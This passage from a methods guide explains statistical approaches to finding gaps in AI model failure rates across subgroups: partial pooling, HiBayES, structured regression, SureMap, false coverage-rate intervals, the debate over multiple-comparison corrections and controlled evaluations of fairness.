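Pooling also narrows the intervals, but it shrinks the gaps between subgroups more, so fewer gaps are significant. The table shows the smallest significant gap between two subgroups of 100 items each, with failure rates around 10%.

| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 8.3 points |
| Bonferroni for all 780 pairs of forty subgroups | 17.0 points |
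| Partial pooling, spread of 1 point | 26.3 points |
| Partial pooling, spread of 3 points | 11.8 points |
| Partial pooling, spread of 6 points | 9.3 points |

The pooling formula doesn't include the number of comparisons. Pooling is stricter than Bonferroni when the subgroups are nearly equal, and almost as lenient as no correction when they clearly differ.

Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools whose true coaching effects had a spread of 5 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. Ordinary tests of the 28 pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. The direction was right for 63% of the significant differences found by ordinary tests and 89% of those found by the multilevel model.

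The multilevel model's claims were more reliable, but it made far fewer of them. It called 0.5% of all pairs significant, compared with 7% for ordinary tests, so it made only about a tenth as many correct claims. The simulation didn't include Bonferroni or BH, so it shows that pooling can serve as a correction for multiple testing, but not that it works better than those methods.

Gelman and colleagues' comparison of average mathematics scores in US states favours pooling more clearly. The states really differ, and the multilevel model supported more claims of a difference between states than tests with an FDR correction did. But part of this gain may come from a looser standard, because the researchers accepted a claim if the model gave a 95% probability that one state was ahead, which is roughly equivalent to a two-sided test at 10%.

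They also accept that standard corrections suit some problems, such as those in genetics, where many effects may really be zero. They give another example of a researcher who reported that very attractive parents have more daughters, based on a survey that allowed about 20 such comparisons. Real differences in sex ratios are usually below 1 percentage point, so the null hypothesis is nearly true and a Bonferroni correction gives a sensible answer.

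### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits multilevel *Bayesian* models to AI evaluation results. Bayesian models combine the data with a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. In HiBayES, each subdomain's success rate varies around the rate for its domain, and each domain's rate varies around the AI model's overall rate. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for another.

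Luettgau and colleagues say that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed because a single model estimates all the rates together. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. HiBayES found that GPT-4o did better on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, and ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. Each benchmark had at least 257 questions, so this comparison is weak evidence about small subgroups. The true success rates were unknown, so the comparison couldn't measure any gain in accuracy.

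The prior for the spread strongly affects estimates for small subgroups. In this comparison, it had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 0.9 percentage points near a failure rate of 10%. With a spread of that size, the pooled estimate for the subgroup with 5 failures in 22 items would be only 10.2%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticise HiBayES for using non-informative priors in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, but the prior in this comparison strongly favours similar rates. Their method runs the analysis with a range of priors and reports the range of results. An auditor could similarly report that this subgroup's estimate runs from 10.3% to 16.0% for spreads of 1 to 6 percentage points.

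HiBayES also treats two rates as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The equivalence rule is unsafe for small subgroups. An interval from 3% to 28% contains one from 9% to 11%, but the first subgroup could easily have twice the failure rate of the second. An equivalence test with a fixed tolerance avoids this mistake.

### Structured regression and SureMap

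Two other methods pool results across overlapping user groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, write the rate for a group such as women under 25 as a sum:

group's rate = baseline + effect of sex + effect of age + effect specific to the group

The regression can also include other explanations, such as the length of a recording. It penalises large effects, so an effect stays in the model only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. With no penalty, each group's estimate is its observed rate, and with a very large penalty, all groups get the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fit.

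A test of structured regression used a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital. Each sample contained 5,000 of 73,988 admissions, and the full set provided the true values. Race, age and gender defined 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients in a sample. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. That coverage is an average over all groups, so the intervals could still miss the true values more often for unusual groups.

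The simple weighting formula was about as accurate as structured regression. The regression's main advantage is that it can test explanations. Herlihy and colleagues used it to test whether speech recognition was worse for Black men than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. They found evidence that it was when they treated 4,282 audio clips as independent, but the evidence disappeared when they averaged the clips from each of the 105 speakers.

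*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum, but estimates a separate spread for each attribute and each combination of attributes. It chooses the spreads with a formula that estimates the method's error from the same data, so it doesn't need to hold any data back. It can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same AI system, and needs only each group's average and size to do so.

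With this borrowed information, SureMap roughly halved the average error on a typical task in a test on US census data, where each task was a state or territory. It did worse than separate estimates in two of the 50. On 20 speech-recognition tasks, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With data from only one other organisation, it beat the methods that used only the auditor's own data. Khodak and colleagues didn't score groups with fewer than 40 people in the full dataset, so the results don't cover the smallest groups.

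SureMap assumes that errors are roughly normal and that individual results have the same variance in every group. Pass-or-fail grades break the second assumption when failure rates differ between groups, because their variance is more than twice as large at a failure rate of 30% as at 10%. Khodak and colleagues also warn that the estimates are biased towards "less disparity", which could make a system look fairer than it is.

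### What pooling does to an unusual subgroup

Gelman and colleagues' simple model assumes that the subgroups are *exchangeable*, meaning that the analyst has no reason in advance to expect a higher rate in one than in another. If an auditor expects more failures on prompts inside long scenarios, the statistical model should include the form of the prompt. Gelman and colleagues also warn against treating 120 combinations of sex, race, treatment and outcome as 120 exchangeable groups.

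Pooling reduces the average error over all subgroups, but can increase the error for a small subgroup that really is different. Suppose the true failure rate in the subgroup of 22 items is 25%. With a spread of 3 points, the pooled estimate would average 12.7%, about half the true rate. Its typical error would be about 12 points, compared with 9 points for the observed rate.

Pooling across attributes can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the failure rate was 16% for young women and older men, and 4% for the other two groups. The separate effects of sex and age are both zero, so the predicted rate is 10% for every group, and the method pulls all four estimates towards that value.

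An auditor can check whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI assistance on five tasks, compared how well models with and without pooling predicted left-out results, and chose a pooled model. This check also measures average performance, so it may miss a problem in one small subgroup.

### Why an estimate doesn't decide what to report

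The pooled estimate of 12.3% has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the model is right, the true rate has an 80% chance of being above 10% and a 16% chance of being above 15%. The auditor still has to choose a limit and decide how likely the true rate must be to exceed it before naming the subgroup in a report. An estimate below the limit doesn't prove that the subgroup is safe.

A list of pooled estimates can also mislead readers about how much the subgroups in a category vary. If the spread and the standard error are both 3 points, the observed rates have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, which overstates the variation, while the pooled estimates have one of about 2.1 points, which understates it. An auditor who wants to describe the variation should report the estimated spread itself.

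*DEPART* (2026) takes this approach to differences between languages. It uses a multilevel model to estimate how much of the variation comes from the language itself and how much from its combination with a particular AI model or benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result, so separate tests would be of little use.

### Gaps that look large because they were selected

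Suppose two subgroups have true failure rates of 15% and 10%, with 100 items each. An observed gap must reach about 9.1 points to be significant in a single test, so any significant gap is at least about 1.8 times the true gap of 5 points. The average significant gap in the right direction is about 11.7 points. A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests makes this exaggeration worse by raising the minimum to 13.8 points.

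Ordinary confidence intervals also lose their stated coverage when subgroups are selected by their results, as with groups found by a search. Suppose forty subgroups all have a true rate of 10%, and an auditor flags those whose 95% intervals exclude 10%. About 95% of the forty intervals will contain the true rate, but every flagged subgroup's interval will miss it.

Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed controlling the *false coverage-statement rate* (FCR), which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. The auditor widens each reported interval according to how many subgroups were selected:

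confidence level = 1 − FCR limit × (subgroups selected / subgroups examined)

If an auditor selects four of forty subgroups and sets the limit at 5%, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.5%. For a subgroup with 20 failures in 100 items, the 95% interval is about 12% to 28%, and the 99.5% interval is about 9% to 31%.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Cherian and Candès's bounds, which hold for all groups at once. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that a guarantee for all groups also holds for the selected results, but a guarantee for the selected results need not hold for all groups. Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, describes even the 2005 intervals as "uniformly inflated", or wider than necessary.

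*Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) gives a way to narrow the adjusted intervals when the auditor selects results in only one direction, such as high failure rates. The new intervals resemble the adjusted ones at the end nearer the selection threshold and the ordinary ones at the other end. In the example, the interval would be roughly 9% to 28%. Its midpoint of about 18% is lower than the observed 20%, so this method also moves a selected estimate back towards the rest.

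Pooled estimates need no further adjustment for selection if the multilevel model is right. The FCR adjustment requires no assumption about the spread of true rates, so it is useful when the auditor doubts that the subgroups are exchangeable.

### Does correction hide harm to small groups?

Some researchers oppose any correction for multiple comparisons. Evidence for Action, a health-equity research programme, cites the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who argued in 1990 that analysts never need to make one. One of his reasons was that a study's other comparisons may be irrelevant to the one in question. For example, a problem with how a model treats Indigenous users is no less serious because the auditor also tested 39 other groups.

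Evidence for Action is less absolute. It accepts corrections in genetics, where researchers test huge numbers of mostly true null hypotheses, but opposes them as the default in research on health inequities. Researchers there often have good reason to expect a difference, and missing one can leave a group without help.

It simulated food insecurity among 1,000 people to show the effect on small groups. A group of 100 people was worse off than the 430 White people by 0.365 standard deviations. The simulation then divided this group into 70 Asian and Pacific Islander people and 30 Indigenous people, with the same disadvantage in both. The average p-value rose from 0.02 for the whole group to 0.04 for the subgroup of 70 and 0.17 for the subgroup of 30. A Bonferroni correction raised the subgroup values to 0.13 and 0.41.

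Average p-values don't show how often a test would find the difference, but the power follows from the group sizes.

| Group | Power without correction | Power with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 91% | 81% |
| 70 Asian and Pacific Islander people | 81% | 63% |
| 30 Indigenous people | 49% | 29% |

The correction makes it harder to find harm in small groups, but the smallest group loses more power from dividing the data into groups. Even without the correction, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

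A common alternative is to test whether all the groups are equal and, if that test rejects, compare them without a correction. Evidence for Action warns that the first test can hide a difference that researchers have good reason to expect. In its simulation, dividing the group raised the test's average p-value from 0.04 to 0.05. The approach also gives strong control for three groups but not for four. In the simulation with four groups, two of the comparisons with White people are true nulls, so the chance of a false finding can approach 10% after the first test correctly rejects.

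Rothman's argument is most convincing when the auditor chose the subgroup in advance for reasons unrelated to the results. It doesn't help an auditor who examines 40 subgroups and reports the worst, because the choice of subgroup then depends on the results for the other 39.

### Protecting small groups without dropping the correction

The auditor can give important subgroups a larger share of the error allowance. Suppose forty subgroups have 100 prompts each and the limit is a 10% failure rate. With an equal Bonferroni split, a subgroup is flagged at 21 failures, which gives 44% power if its true failure rate is 20%. If five priority subgroups share half of the 5% allowance, their threshold drops to 19 failures and their power rises to 64%. The threshold for the other 35 rises to 22, and their power falls to 35%. The chance of any false flag stays within 5% as long as the auditor sets the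 shares before seeing the results.

A looser significance level also works well when a flag only leads to more testing. If the auditor tests each subgroup at the 10% level, a subgroup with 15 or more failures is flagged, and the test has 92% power to detect a true failure rate of 20%. When only one subgroup is bad and the others are exactly at the limit, the auditor flags about four subgroups on average, roughly three of them falsely. The auditor then writes 200 new prompts for each flagged subgroup and applies a Bonferroni correction only to the new tests. The chance of both flagging and confirming the bad subgroup is about 88%.

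This second stage uses about 800 new prompts, none of which can repeat the old ones. Spreading the new prompts over all forty subgroups in a single corrected test would raise power only from 44% to about 54%.

Collecting more data also makes the estimates for small subgroups more precise, which weights and looser levels do not. An AI auditor can often write more prompts for a small subgroup, whereas a health researcher may be unable to find more people. But if the audit uses real conversations, more data from a rare user group may be just as hard to find.

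### A real difference need not be unfair

Even a difference that passes every statistical test doesn't prove unfair treatment. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. For example, a medical model may make more errors in a group whose cases are harder to predict, even if it makes the best possible use of the available information.

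Their theory concerns models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, but failure rates in an AI audit raise the same issue. Suppose a model fails on 5% of short prompts and 25% of long ones, regardless of who writes them. If 20% of one group's prompts and 60% of another's are long, the groups' failure rates are 9% and 17%. The difference is real, but it comes entirely from prompt length.

A model can also have the same overall failure rate on two groups while treating them unequally. Suppose half of group A's prompts are long, and the model fails on 5% of the group's short prompts and 25% of its long ones. A tenth of group B's prompts are long, and the model fails on 12% of that group's short prompts and 42% of its long ones. Both groups have an overall failure rate of 15%, although the model is worse for group B on both kinds of prompt.

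Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a *controlled evaluation* to the usual comparison. The auditor reweights the whole population's results to match the subgroup's mix of prompts, or of some other factor, then compares the two rates. After reweighting, the gap in the first example disappears, and a gap appears in the second.

In census data, the information a model used partly explained differences between racial and ethnic groups in how well it predicted income, but generally didn't explain the differences in how well it predicted public health insurance coverage.

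A gap that disappears after reweighting can still be the developer's fault. The model may fail on long prompts because its training included too few of them, and users who write long prompts still get worse answers. Herlihy and colleagues similarly argue that a harmless-looking explanation for a gap doesn't reduce the harm, but can show the developer what to fix.

Reweighting also can't correct for a biased sample unless the auditor knows or assumes how the bias arose. If an audit includes only conversations that users reported, a group that rarely reports conversations may appear to have few failures even if the model serves it badly.
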